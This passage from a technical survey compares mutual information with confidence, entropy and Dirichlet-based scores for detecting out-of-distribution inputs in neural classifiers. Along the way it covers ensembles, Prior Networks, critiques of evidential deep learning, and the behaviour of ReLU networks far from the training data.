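The loss is a proper scoring rule if no prediction has a lower expected loss than $p$, so that $L(p,p) \le L(q,p)$ for every $q$. A forecaster then cannot lower their expected loss by reporting probabilities other than the ones they believe. The expected loss $L(q,p)$ is the sum of $L(p,p)$, which remains even with the perfect prediction, and $L(q,p) - L(p,p)$, the extra loss from predicting $q$ instead of $p$.

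For a new input we don't know $p$. Hofman and colleagues treat each version's prediction $p^{(m)}$ as a candidate for the truth, predict the average $\bar p$, and average the losses over the candidates:

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m L\bigl(\bar p, p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m L\bigl(p^{(m)}, p^{(m)}\bigr)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \text{epistemic}$$

The epistemic part is the loss we could expect to avoid by learning which candidate is true. The total simplifies to $L(\bar p, \bar p)$ because the expected loss is linear in its second argument.

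Log loss, $\ell(q,y) = -\ln q_y$, gives the decomposition above, in which the total is the predictive entropy, the aleatoric part is the average entropy, and the epistemic part is MI. Zero-one loss is 1 if the most likely class in $q$ is wrong and 0 otherwise. Under $\bar p$, the most likely class is wrong with probability $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$, so the total is one minus confidence. Brier loss is the sum of squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the label, with the label written as 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. In the table, $\hat k$ is the most likely class in $\bar p$, and the last column splits the total for the letter into its aleatoric and epistemic parts.

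| Loss | Total | Aleatoric part: mean over versions of | Epistemic part: mean over versions of | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | $1 - \max_k \bar p_k$ | $1 - \max_k p^{(m)}_k$ | $\max_k p^{(m)}_k - p^{(m)}_{\hat k}$ | 0.5 = 0.1 + 0.4 |
| Log | $H(\bar p)$ | $H(p^{(m)})$ | $\text{KL}(p^{(m)}\,\Vert\,\bar p)$ | 0.693 = 0.325 + 0.368 |
| Brier | $1 - \sum_k \bar p_k^2$ | $1 - \sum_k (p^{(m)}_k)^2$ | $\sum_k (p^{(m)}_k - \bar p_k)^2$ | 0.5 = 0.18 + 0.32 |

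Confidence and MI differ in both the loss and the component, so a study that finds one better than the other doesn't show which difference is responsible. Predictive entropy differs from confidence only in the loss and from MI only in the component, so comparing it with each of them separates the two effects. The epistemic component under zero-one loss would also work, though Hofman and colleagues believe that nobody had used it in machine learning before.

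With two classes, replacing confidence with entropy has no effect on detection, because both always rank inputs the same way. Any difference in ranking between confidence and MI then comes from subtracting the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks both predict (0.6, 0.4) for one input, and predict (0.99, 0.01) and (0.61, 0.39) for another, which average to (0.8, 0.2). The first input is more suspicious by confidence (0.6 against 0.8) and by entropy (0.67 nats against 0.50), but less suspicious by MI (0 against 0.14 nats). With more classes, switching to entropy and subtracting the average can each change the ranking.

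The choice of loss also affects the epistemic column. Under zero-one loss, the epistemic part is above zero only when the networks disagree about the most likely class. Both networks favour the same class for the second input, so the epistemic part is zero there, even though MI is not. Hofman and colleagues argue that the loss should suit the task, and MI did best in their own tests of OOD detection.

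Many comparisons also change a third thing, which is whether the confidence comes from an averaged prediction. It does in the table, but the usual baseline is the confidence of one ordinary network. Any difference between that baseline and an ensemble's MI therefore includes any effect of averaging.

### Softmax variance

Some researchers use a simpler measure of disagreement. They compute the variance of each class probability across the samples, then average over the classes. This softmax variance equals the epistemic part of the uncertainty under Brier loss, divided by the number of classes. That number is fixed for a given classifier, so the two scores rank inputs identically.

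Smith and Gal wanted to know why softmax variance, an ad hoc measure, worked fairly well at detecting adversarial examples. They expanded the logarithms in MI as a series and found that the leading term is the softmax variance times a constant. They argue that the variance works because it approximates MI.

It is an imperfect one, because it gives every class the same weight. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) derives a more exact leading term for models with a lot of training data:

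$$\text{MI} \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \frac{\sigma_k^2}{p_k}$$

Here $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the probability of class $k$, and $p_k$ is its true probability. The variances shrink as the training set grows, and MI shrinks with them. Because each variance is divided by $p_k$, disagreement about an unlikely class adds more to MI. For example, two networks that give a class probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55 have the same softmax variance as two that give it 0.90 and 1.00, but MI is 0.005 nats for the first pair and 0.036 for the second, about seven times as high. An input can therefore have unusually high MI but ordinary softmax variance if the networks disagree about whether a second class is possible at all.

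Variance can also be used for models that predict numbers. Depeweg and colleagues split a prediction's variance into the average variance within the versions and the variance between their means. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the variance between means loosely follows MI if each version predicts close to a bell curve of roughly constant width. The two measures diverge for predictions with several peaks or heavy tails.

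### Other predictors and other stand-ins for the truth

MI compares each version's prediction with the average, which is one of several possible comparisons. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) starts from the cross-entropy between the prediction in use and the true distribution. The prediction can be that of one given network, the average, or that of a version drawn at random each time. The true distribution is unknown, so a single reference model, the average, or every version in turn can stand in for it. These options combine into nine measures, each with a KL divergence as its epistemic part.

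Leaving out the single reference model, these are the epistemic parts for the letter:

| Predictor | Truth represented by the average | Truth represented by each version in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.368 | 0.879 |
| The average | 0 | 0.511 |
| A random version | 0.368 (MI) | 0.879 |

The first and last rows match only because the example is symmetric. If the average prediction is both the predictor and the stand-in for the truth, the epistemic part is zero, and Schweighofer and colleagues count all the predictive entropy as aleatoric. The same 0.693 nats can therefore be labeled total uncertainty or purely aleatoric uncertainty, because the label depends on the chosen comparison as much as on the input.

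The bottom right entry is the mean divergence between pairs of versions. *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) proposed it as a replacement for MI. One argument for it is that any version could be the true model, but the average may not match any plausible model. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2024), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Proper Scoring Rules*, reached the same measure from their framework by letting the learner predict with a random version. They considered this more faithful to what the learner believes.

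The pairwise measure equals MI plus the divergence in the opposite direction, from the average to each version. For the letter, that is 0.368 + 0.511 = 0.879. This holds only if each version is also paired with itself. The sample formula of Schweighofer and colleagues divides by $N(N-1)$ instead of $N^2$ for $N$ samples, which would double the result for two networks to 1.76.

Unlike MI, the pairwise measure has no upper limit. If the two networks' confidence in their opposite answers rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, MI rises only from 0.64 to 0.69 nats, which is close to its maximum, while the pairwise measure doubles from 2.3 to 4.6. The pairwise measure can therefore still rank inputs on which MI has levelled off, but it depends heavily on very small probabilities, which are often unreliable.

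The choice of measure seems to matter more for some inputs than for others. Schweighofer and colleagues trained ensembles of ten networks on CIFAR-10 and compared how their nine measures ranked inputs. MI, the pairwise measure and the opposite divergence ranked ordinary test images very similarly. On LSUN, a set of scene photographs used as OOD data, the nine rankings agreed much less, though these three were still among the most alike.

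## Mutual information from a single network

An ordinary trained network makes one prediction for each input, so $M = 1$ and the average prediction is the prediction itself. MI is then $H(p) - H(p) = 0$ for every input, and because all inputs tie, the AUROC is 50% on any test. Yet *On the Importance of Regularisation & Auxiliary Information in OOD Detection* (Mitros and Mac Namee, 2021) lists an MI AUROC of 63.62% for a network trained with plain cross-entropy. That value must come from a different calculation, possibly one that treats the logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution to get a spread of predictions from a single set of weights.

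### From logits to a distribution over predictions

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over lists of class probabilities. For a classifier of cats and dogs, one draw might be (0.7, 0.3) and the next (0.4, 0.6). The distribution has a positive parameter $\alpha_k$ for each class, and its density at the probabilities $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K$ is proportional to $\prod_k \mu_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$. The average probability of class $k$ is $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0 = \sum_k \alpha_k$ is called the precision. For a given average, draws lie closer to it when the precision is higher. With parameters (1, 1), all cat probabilities between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With (10, 10), the average is still 0.5, but most draws lie between 0.3 and 0.7.

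Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that an ordinary classifier already fits this description. If $\alpha_k = e^{z_k}$, the average draw is exactly the softmax prediction. The draws can then take the place of an ensemble's separate predictions in the calculation of MI. No sampling is necessary, because the average entropy has an exact formula:

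$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[H(\mu)\bigr] = \sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\Bigl(\psi(\alpha_0+1) - \psi(\alpha_k+1)\Bigr)$$

Here $\psi$ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The formula follows from two facts. The average of $\ln \mu_k$ under a Dirichlet distribution is $\psi(\alpha_k) - \psi(\alpha_0)$, and weighting the distribution by $\mu_k$ gives another Dirichlet distribution in which $\alpha_k$ is larger by one. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey of these methods, includes a step-by-step derivation. Subtracting the average entropy from the predictive entropy gives

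$$\text{MI} = -\sum_k \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0} - \psi(\alpha_k+1) + \psi(\alpha_0+1)\right)$$

For whole numbers, differences of $\psi$ are sums of fractions. With parameters (1, 1), the average entropy is $\psi(3) - \psi(2) = 1/2$, so MI is $\ln 2 - 0.5 = 0.193$ nats. With (10, 10), the average entropy is $1/11 + 1/12 + \dots + 1/20 = 0.669$, and MI falls to 0.024 nats. The prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in both cases, so confidence and predictive entropy are the same.

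In an ensemble, MI is the information that the label gives about which version of the model is right. In a single network, the weights are fixed, and MI is the information that the label gives about the class probabilities of one input. Malinin and Gales call the uncertainty in the first case "model uncertainty" and in the second "distributional uncertainty", meaning uncertainty due to a mismatch between training and test data. The second name fits only if the Dirichlet distribution is wider on unfamiliar inputs.

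### What cross-entropy leaves open

Cross-entropy training does not ensure this. Adding a constant $c$ to every logit does not change the softmax probabilities or the loss, but it multiplies every $\alpha_k$, and therefore the precision, by $e^c$. For example, the parameters (1, 1) correspond to logits of (0, 0), and (10, 10) to logits of (2.3, 2.3). The loss is 0.693 for both, whichever label is correct, but MI differs by a factor of eight. The constant can also differ between inputs without affecting the loss.

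The precision of a trained network still isn't arbitrary in practice. The gradients of cross-entropy with respect to the logits add up to zero, so the loss doesn't directly push the average logit up or down. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, tends to pull that average towards zero. If it reaches zero, then $\ln\alpha_0 = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \ln p_k$, and the precision depends only on the softmax probabilities. Dirichlet MI may still detect some OOD inputs in that case, but like confidence and entropy, it is a function of those probabilities alone.

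OOD researchers also use the precision under another name. The energy score of an input is

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k e^{z_k} = -\ln \alpha_0$$

High energy means low precision and indicates an OOD input.

| Logits | Dirichlet parameters | Prediction | Energy | MI (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.69 | 0.193 |
| (2.30, 2.30) | (10, 10) | (0.5, 0.5) | −3.00 | 0.024 |
| (2.94, 0) | (19, 1) | (0.95, 0.05) | −3.00 | 0.021 |
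| (3.00, −4.61) | (20, 0.01) | (0.9995, 0.0005) | −3.00 | 0.002 |

When all the parameters are well above 1, MI is close to $(K-1)/(2(\alpha_0+1))$, which follows from the approximation of MI by class variances. For (10, 10), this gives 0.0238, and the exact value is 0.0244. In this case, MI ranks inputs almost exactly as energy does. But exponentiated logits are often far below 1 for unlikely classes, so the two scores can rank inputs differently on an ordinary classifier. In the last row, the energy is the same as in the two rows above it, but MI is about a tenth as large.

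### Training the precision deliberately

Malinin and Gales proposed Prior Networks to give the precision a meaning. A Prior Network has the same outputs as an ordinary classifier, but its loss specifies the whole Dirichlet distribution. A clear image of a cat should get a narrow distribution near certainty about "cat". An image that could equally well be a cat or a dog should get a narrow distribution around (0.5, 0.5). An unfamiliar image should get a flat distribution, in which all predictions are equally likely. The loss has one term for ID inputs and one for OOD inputs:

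$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(\hat\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha(x))\bigr)\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{OOD}}\Bigl[\text{KL}\bigl(\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha(x))\bigr)\Bigr]$$

The target $\hat\alpha$ puts nearly all its weight on the correct class, and the researcher chooses its precision. Malinin and Gales used 1,000 for both of their digit networks and 100 for CIFAR-10.

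The second term requires OOD examples during training, although nobody knows in advance what OOD inputs will look like. Malinin and Gales generated artificial images for the network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and used CIFAR-100 photographs for the CIFAR-10 network. Their follow-up paper, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), swaps the two distributions inside the KL divergence. The paper describes a Prior Network as emulating an ensemble without the computation that sampling requires.

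Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a Dirichlet distribution without OOD examples. As *Uncertainty Estimation by Fisher Information-based Evidential Deep Learning* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains, the network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence $e_k$ for each class, and $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$. The belief in each class is $e_k/\alpha_0$, and the uncertainty is the remaining $K/\alpha_0$. With two classes and no evidence, the uncertainty is 1. With evidence of 9 for each class, the beliefs are 0.45 each and the uncertainty is 0.1.

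The evidential loss is the expected squared error between the label and a draw from the Dirichlet distribution, plus a penalty with weight $\lambda$ on evidence for the wrong classes. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the draws. More evidence reduces that variance, so this loss, unlike cross-entropy, depends on the precision. But without OOD examples, it constrains the precision only on training inputs, so the evidence for an unfamiliar input is again whatever the trained weights happen to produce.

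### Four scores on the same networks

Malinin and Gales compared confidence, entropy and MI with a fourth score, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution:

$$-\int \text{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha)\,\ln \text{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha)\,d\mu$$

Differential entropy measures how widely the predictions themselves are spread and is highest when the distribution over predictions is flat. Computing it requires a density, which a finite set of predictions does not have. The table gives AUROC percentages for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

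| OOD images | Network | Confidence | Entropy | MI | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Plain | 90.1 | 90.8 | – | – |
| SVHN | Test-time dropout | 89.6 | 90.6 | 83.7 | – |
| SVHN | Prior Network | 98.1 | 98.2 | 98.2 | 98.5 |
| LSUN | Plain | 89.8 | 91.4 | – | – |
| LSUN | Test-time dropout | 89.1 | 90.9 | 89.3 | – |
| LSUN | Prior Network | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Plain | 87.5 | 88.7 | – | – |
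| Tiny ImageNet | Test-time dropout | 87.6 | 89.2 | 86.9 | – |
| Tiny ImageNet | Prior Network | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 94.6 |

Malinin and Gales left the mutual information entry blank for the plain network, even though they had shown how to read its logits as Dirichlet parameters. This avoids confusing readers with a number for a distribution that the network never learned.

The Prior Network was 3 to 8 points better than the plain network, but its four scores differed by at most 0.4 points. Training pushed OOD inputs towards a flat Dirichlet distribution, whose average is a uniform prediction, so it lowered confidence and raised both entropy and MI. Unlike the other two networks, the Prior Network had trained on CIFAR-100 photographs as OOD examples, so its gain combines the effects of the extra data and the Dirichlet loss.

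Under test-time dropout, the choice of score mattered more. MI was 6.9 points worse than entropy on SVHN. But when Malinin and Gales trained networks on SVHN and used LSUN as OOD data, MI from dropout reached 97.0%, slightly above entropy at 96.3%. Neither score was consistently better, even with the same architecture and approximation.

Malinin and Gales suspected that the scores agreed on the Prior Network because the classes were easy to tell apart, leaving little aleatoric uncertainty. They first tested this on artificial data with three overlapping classes. Entropy was high both where the classes overlapped and far from the training data, while differential entropy was high only far from the data. They then added heavy noise to the MNIST networks' inputs in both training and testing, and used Omniglot characters as OOD data. The AUROC of a plain network's entropy fell from 98.8% to 58.4%,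 and that of dropout's MI fell from 99.3% to 79.1%. The Prior Network's differential entropy stayed at 99.8%, but its MI scored 22.3%, well below chance, because the noisy digits usually had higher MI than the Omniglot characters.

The loss may explain this reversal, which is surprising because MI is supposed to exclude aleatoric uncertainty. When similar noisy images have different labels, one Dirichlet distribution has to fit narrow targets around several classes. Parameters below 1 allow this, since most draws then put nearly all the probability on a single class. For parameters (0.1, 0.1), MI is 0.56 nats, compared with 0.19 for the flat distribution, but differential entropy is −6.26, compared with 0. If the noisy digits received parameters like these, MI would rank them as more OOD-like than inputs with a flat distribution, while differential entropy would correctly rank them as less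 OOD-like.

### Criticism of evidential methods

Detecting OOD inputs well does not show that a network measures its own lack of knowledge. Epistemic uncertainty should shrink towards zero on familiar inputs as the training set grows. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued in 2022 that evidential methods fail this requirement. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, found an error in their proofs but reached the same conclusion by another route. They showed that several evidential losses, and the 2019 version of Prior Networks, are minimised on ID inputs by the parameters

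$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{\eta_k(x)}{\lambda}$$

where $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The number of training examples does not appear. Take images for which the labels "4" and "9" are equally likely. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the best parameters are (6, 6) and MI is 0.040 nats. With $\lambda = 0.01$, they are (51, 51) and MI is 0.005 nats. A million more images would change neither value, because the researcher's choice of $\lambda$ fixes them. When Shen and colleagues trained networks on data sets of different sizes, accuracy rose with more data but average MI stayed almost constant.

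Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, compared evidential networks with a direct measurement of how much predictions vary with the training set. They drew 100 training sets from the same artificial distribution and trained an ordinary network on each. The evidential networks' distributions differed substantially from the variation among these networks' predictions, both where there was training data and where there was none. Changing $\lambda$ didn't fix the mismatch.

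The theory of Jürgens and colleagues suggests why. If the loss depends only on the average prediction, as with cross-entropy, many Dirichlet distributions fit equally well. If the loss is instead averaged over draws from the Dirichlet, as in the squared-error version, a distribution with no spread is among the best solutions. A penalty prevents this collapse but then determines the amount of spread. In their experiments without a penalty, the parameters varied widely between runs on the same data under the first loss. Under the second, they were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data.

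Despite both critiques, evidential scores can still be useful for OOD detection, which only requires them to rank inputs correctly. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains the good results. Shen and colleagues interpret evidential networks as energy-based detectors. An existing energy-based method adds a penalty to cross-entropy when the energy of ID inputs is too high or that of OOD inputs is too low. Evidential training with OOD examples has almost the same effect, because it pushes the precision towards $1/\lambda$ on ID inputs and towards $K$ on OOD inputs. In tests on CIFAR-10, a smaller $\lambda$ generally improved detection, even though it lowered MI on ID inputs for reasons unrelated to the amount of data.

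Some researchers have responded by changing the methods. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on $\lambda$ and propose a loss that reduces the penalty on evidence for plausible alternative classes, such as "9" for an ambiguous 4. Shen and colleagues' theorem does not cover this loss, but they tested it and found no significant advantage over other evidential losses. Other methods estimate the evidence from the density of training data around an input, so the evidence should decrease far from the data. These methods also had no clear advantage in the experiments, and they performed poorly when the network's features had more than a few dimensions.

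Shen and colleagues recommend using several models during training. They train networks on different random subsets of the data and then train one Dirichlet network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The resulting MI does fall as the data set grows. In their experiments, this approach and an older one that imitates an ordinary ensemble detected OOD inputs better than the other evidential methods, especially on CIFAR-100. Prediction still takes one pass through one network, but training requires much more computation.

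### A definition without a logarithm

An earlier paper from the group behind the 63.62% also reports MI for a plain network. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020), in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared such a network with four other methods, including Prior Networks and test-time dropout. They print the definition of MI as

$$\mathbb{E}_{p(x,y)}\left[\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}\right]$$

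This formula lacks the logarithm in the standard definition, so independent variables would score 1 instead of 0. In the two-network example with the digit and the letter, the values would be 1 and 1.64 instead of 0 and 0.37. The missing logarithm may just be a misprint. The explanation that follows is also unclear. It suggests that one variable could be the entropy of the predictions and the other the entropy of a "Dirichlet mixture", but it doesn't specify the mixture's parameters or the joint distribution of the two entropies.

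Mitros and colleagues state that all their scores can be computed from a plain network's outputs, and they use such a network as the baseline. With MI as the score, Prior Networks' AUROC averaged 7.3% higher than the baseline's, and dropout's averaged 6.2% higher. If the baseline's MI had been computed from a single sampled prediction, it would have been zero for every input. The baseline's AUROC would then have been 50%, and a 7.3% gain would put Prior Networks at only about 54%. Prior Networks averaged 94% with entropy, so the baseline's AUROC with MI was probably well above 50%, which would rule out a single sampled prediction as the source of the MI. A Dirichlet calculation could produce such a baseline, but the printed definition does not establish that they used one. The summary table should also be read with caution because it lists dropout's average gain with entropy as 6.48%, whereas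 the detailed results give 2.76%.

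## When mutual information tracks epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs

The usual argument for MI as an OOD score has two steps. MI measures epistemic uncertainty, and epistemic uncertainty is high on inputs unlike the training data, so high MI should indicate an OOD input. The example of the ambiguous digit and the unfamiliar letter relied on both steps without justifying them, since the disagreement between the two networks about the letter was only an assumption. Either step can fail without the other. MI might measure a posterior's epistemic uncertainty perfectly and still be zero for a letter that every plausible network labels "4". Networks might also disagree about a letter for reasons that have little to do with a lack of data.

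### What MI leaves out

In the Bayesian argument for the first step, a posterior over possible models represents what a learner knows. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) treats epistemic uncertainty as a property of this posterior that is higher when the posterior is less concentrated. Fixing one model removes the epistemic uncertainty, which is why the argument counts the models' average entropy as aleatoric and the rest of the total entropy, MI, as epistemic.

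But the posterior covers only the models that the researcher allowed. Suppose half of all images of some kind have a faint mark, and the label is "4" for 90% of the marked images and 10% of the unmarked ones. If a classifier cannot detect the mark, then with enough data all its plausible versions give "4" a probability of 0.5 on every such image, so MI is close to zero and the average entropy is 0.693 nats. For a classifier that can detect the mark, the average entropy would be only 0.325 nats. The other 0.368 nats come from a poor choice of model, yet the decomposition counts them as aleatoric.

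MI can also be too high, because it is calculated as if one of the versions were right. For the letter, learning which version is right should reduce the entropy from 0.693 to 0.325 nats. Suppose a researcher asks a thousand readers to label the letter "4" or "9", and they split evenly. After retraining on these labels, both networks should predict 0.5, so the entropy stays at 0.693 nats. This is compatible with the view in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* that MI is an imperfect estimator of other quantities.

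Wimmer and colleagues report incoherencies in both MI and average entropy, and question whether total uncertainty is the sum of an aleatoric and an epistemic part. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains that these measures have a meaningful interpretation for a single predicted distribution, and that the dispute is about using them for a distribution over predictions.

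A learner that knows nothing about the probability of "4", and treats all values between 0 and 1 as equally plausible, has a flat Dirichlet distribution and an MI of 0.193 nats. A second learner that has ruled out every value except 0 and 1, and considers those two equally plausible, has an MI of 0.693 nats, the maximum for two classes. If epistemic uncertainty means ignorance of the true class probabilities, it seems odd that the second learner should have more of it. It is also odd that 72% of the first learner's uncertainty (an average entropy of 0.5 nats) counts as aleatoric, even though that learner has no evidence that the labels are noisy.

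MI also depends on where the predictions lie between 0 and 1, which is why probabilities of 0.90 and 1.00 gave about seven times the MI of 0.45 and 0.55, although both pairs are 0.10 apart. If epistemic uncertainty is only about how precisely we know the probability, the two pairs should have the same score.

A defender of MI can answer both objections by interpreting it as the information in one label. A single label removes all of the second learner's uncertainty but narrows the first learner's flat distribution only a little. Jain and Bates argue in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* that it also makes sense for MI to differ with the location of the predictions. If predictions vary although the true outcome is nearly certain, more data can remove most of the uncertainty. However, the goal of OOD detection is to identify unfamiliar inputs, and the information in an input's label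 is only indirect evidence that the input is unfamiliar.

### Ensembles without a posterior

Because an ensemble has no explicit prior, Jain and Bates ask what its MI measures without the Bayesian interpretation. They start from the bootstrap, which gives the training examples random weights to imitate drawing a new training set. They train a network on each reweighted set and compute MI from the networks' predictions. Jain and Bates prove that the ratio of Bayesian MI to this bootstrap MI converges to 1 as the number of training examples $n$ grows, and that both MI values shrink in proportion to $1/n$. The proof assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the data correctly and that this setting can be identified from the data.

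The bootstrap estimate splits into two parts. The resampling part measures how much predictions change with the reweighted data after averaging over random seeds. The seed part measures how much they change with the seed when the data stay fixed. An ordinary ensemble measures only the effect of the seed, on the original data. Jain and Bates compared these quantities on four tasks, using the slopes of fitted lines as ratios:

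| Task | Resampling part ÷ seed part | Ensemble MI ÷ seed part | Rank correlation of ensemble MI and seed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Skin lesions | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| News articles | 0.42 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

Jain and Bates conclude that ensembles work well because they capture the larger part of an estimate that is correct for large $n$. But the result also weakens the link to the theory, because the seed would make no difference if the data identified one best setting of the parameters and training found it. In these experiments, the seed mattered more than the data. Jain and Bates call the assumptions of correct specification and identifiability tenuous for deep networks.

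We therefore don't have to interpret ensemble MI in Bayesian terms. We can treat it as a measure of how much a prediction depends on arbitrary choices in training. It could still be a good OOD score if predictions depend more on those choices when inputs are unfamiliar, but the four experiments don't show whether they do, because their test inputs came from the same data sets as their training inputs.

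### More data, less disagreement

The second step of the argument is also intuitive. Training data constrain a model's predictions more tightly near the data than elsewhere, so plausible models should disagree more as inputs become less familiar. MI should also avoid a weakness of single-network scores, which can confuse ambiguous images with unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues tested such scores on ImageNet photographs for which human annotators had found several valid labels. The scores separated these familiar but ambiguous images from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. MI stays low on an ambiguous image if several networks agree that it has two plausible labels.

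MI is less clearly useful when a network is confidently wrong. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish automobiles from trucks and then showed it images of dogs. It labelled many of the dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. MI can detect these dogs only if other networks trained on the same vehicle images make different predictions for them.

Li and colleagues argue that this becomes less likely with more ID data. In the limit of unlimited data, the posterior over the parameters narrows to a point, so all versions of the model make the same predictions and MI is zero for every input. The cat-dog classifier would then have no epistemic uncertainty about the label of an aeroplane, even though it was never trained on one and the image is OOD. They conclude that uncertainty about the label, even its epistemic part, does not measure whether the input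 comes from another distribution.

They illustrate this with a ResNet-18 convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They kept its features fixed and trained a new linear layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, using a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the layer's weights. As the training set grew, the posterior narrowed and performance worsened, approaching that of a single network with the most probable weights. The paper shows this only in a figure that plots the confidence of the averaged prediction, so the experiment doesn't measure how MI changes.

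Confidence reflects both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. As the posterior narrows, only the aleatoric part remains, so an averaged network must end up with the same confidence as a single one. MI measures only the epistemic part, so it shrinks toward zero, but it may still rank inputs in the same order. In Jain and Bates's approximation, MI equals an input-dependent quantity divided by the number of training examples, $n$. Suppose an ID input has an MI of 0.004 and an OOD input has 0.04 after training on 10,000 examples. With 100,000 examples, we would expect 0.0004 and 0.004. A threshold set between the original two values would now accept both inputs, but their order, and therefore their contribution to AUROC, would be unchanged.

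A decrease in MI therefore does not by itself show that detection gets worse. But if the OOD input starts with the lower MI, for example because all versions are confident about it, more ID data will not correct the order either.

Another reply is that the posterior need not collapse on unfamiliar inputs. A linear layer on fixed features has few weights, so a large data set can determine its predictions on all inputs. A more flexible model can fit every cat and dog image in many ways that give different predictions on aeroplanes, and more cat and dog images won't rule these fits out. Whether the posterior still gives these fits weight depends on the prior.

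Placing the prior on functions instead of weights can keep MI from shrinking far from the training data as the training set grows. A Gaussian process, for instance, specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated, and this correlation usually falls towards zero with distance. Suppose the output is the difference between the two logits of a two-class model. Far from all the training inputs, the labels provide almost no information about this difference, so its posterior stays close to the prior. If the prior there has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, MI is 0.23 nats, whether the training set contains a hundred examples or a million.

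This makes the second step hold for distant inputs, but only because the prior guarantees it. Which inputs count as unfamiliar also depends on the distance measure. If a new class is close to a known one by that measure, MI can still be low. Li and colleagues cite work on function-space inference but do not test it in their experiment.

### Far from the training data

Disagreement between ordinary networks does not necessarily increase with distance from the training data. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) studies how several scores behave as an input moves infinitely far away. Its theorem applies to networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative values and leave positive values unchanged.

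A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions with flat boundaries. Within each region, the same units are active, so the logits are a linear function of the input:

$$z = Vx + a$$

The entry $v_{cd}$ of the matrix $V$ is the slope of the logit for class $c$ with respect to feature $d$. Multiplying one feature of an input by larger and larger factors moves the input along a straight line. A straight line cannot re-enter a convex region after leaving it, and there are finitely many regions, so the input eventually stays in one of them.

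The theorem assumes that $V$ has no zero entries in this last region, so every logit goes to plus or minus infinity. If the slopes for the scaled feature also differ between classes, the softmax probability of one class approaches 1. With logits of $2x$ and $x$, for example, the first class has a probability of 0.73 at $x = 1$, 0.993 at $x = 5$ and 0.99995 at $x = 10$.

For an ensemble or test-time dropout, the assumption must hold for every version of the network in its own last region. Each version's probabilities then level off, and so do confidence, predictive entropy, softmax variance and MI, which are all functions of those probabilities. Ulmer and Cinà prove this by showing that the gradient of each score goes to zero.

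The gradient result also requires the slopes to differ. If the logits are $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, no slope is zero, but increasing $x_1$ doesn't change the probabilities, which still depend on $x_2$. The scores still converge, but their gradients may not go to zero.

When both conditions hold, each network is certain of one class in the limit, so its own entropy is zero. The scores then depend only on how many networks predict each class. For five networks and two classes, the possible limits are:

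| Networks predicting each class | Confidence | Predictive entropy | Average entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 and 2 | 0.6 | 0.673 | 0 | 0.673 |

If all five networks agree, every score takes its most ID-like value, as it always does with a single network. If they split, MI equals predictive entropy on that input, but MI can still be the better detector because it scores the ambiguous digit lower. The digit's predictive entropy is 0.693 nats, higher than that of any distant input in the table, but its MI is zero, lower than that of the distant inputs that split the networks.

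The theorem is therefore less damaging for ensembles than for single networks. Ulmer and Cinà expect a reliable detector to become more uncertain as an input moves away from the training data. All these scores have a maximum, but a score that levels off near its maximum would still work well. The level at which a score settles therefore matters, and Ulmer and Cinà leave open how it depends on the diversity of the networks.

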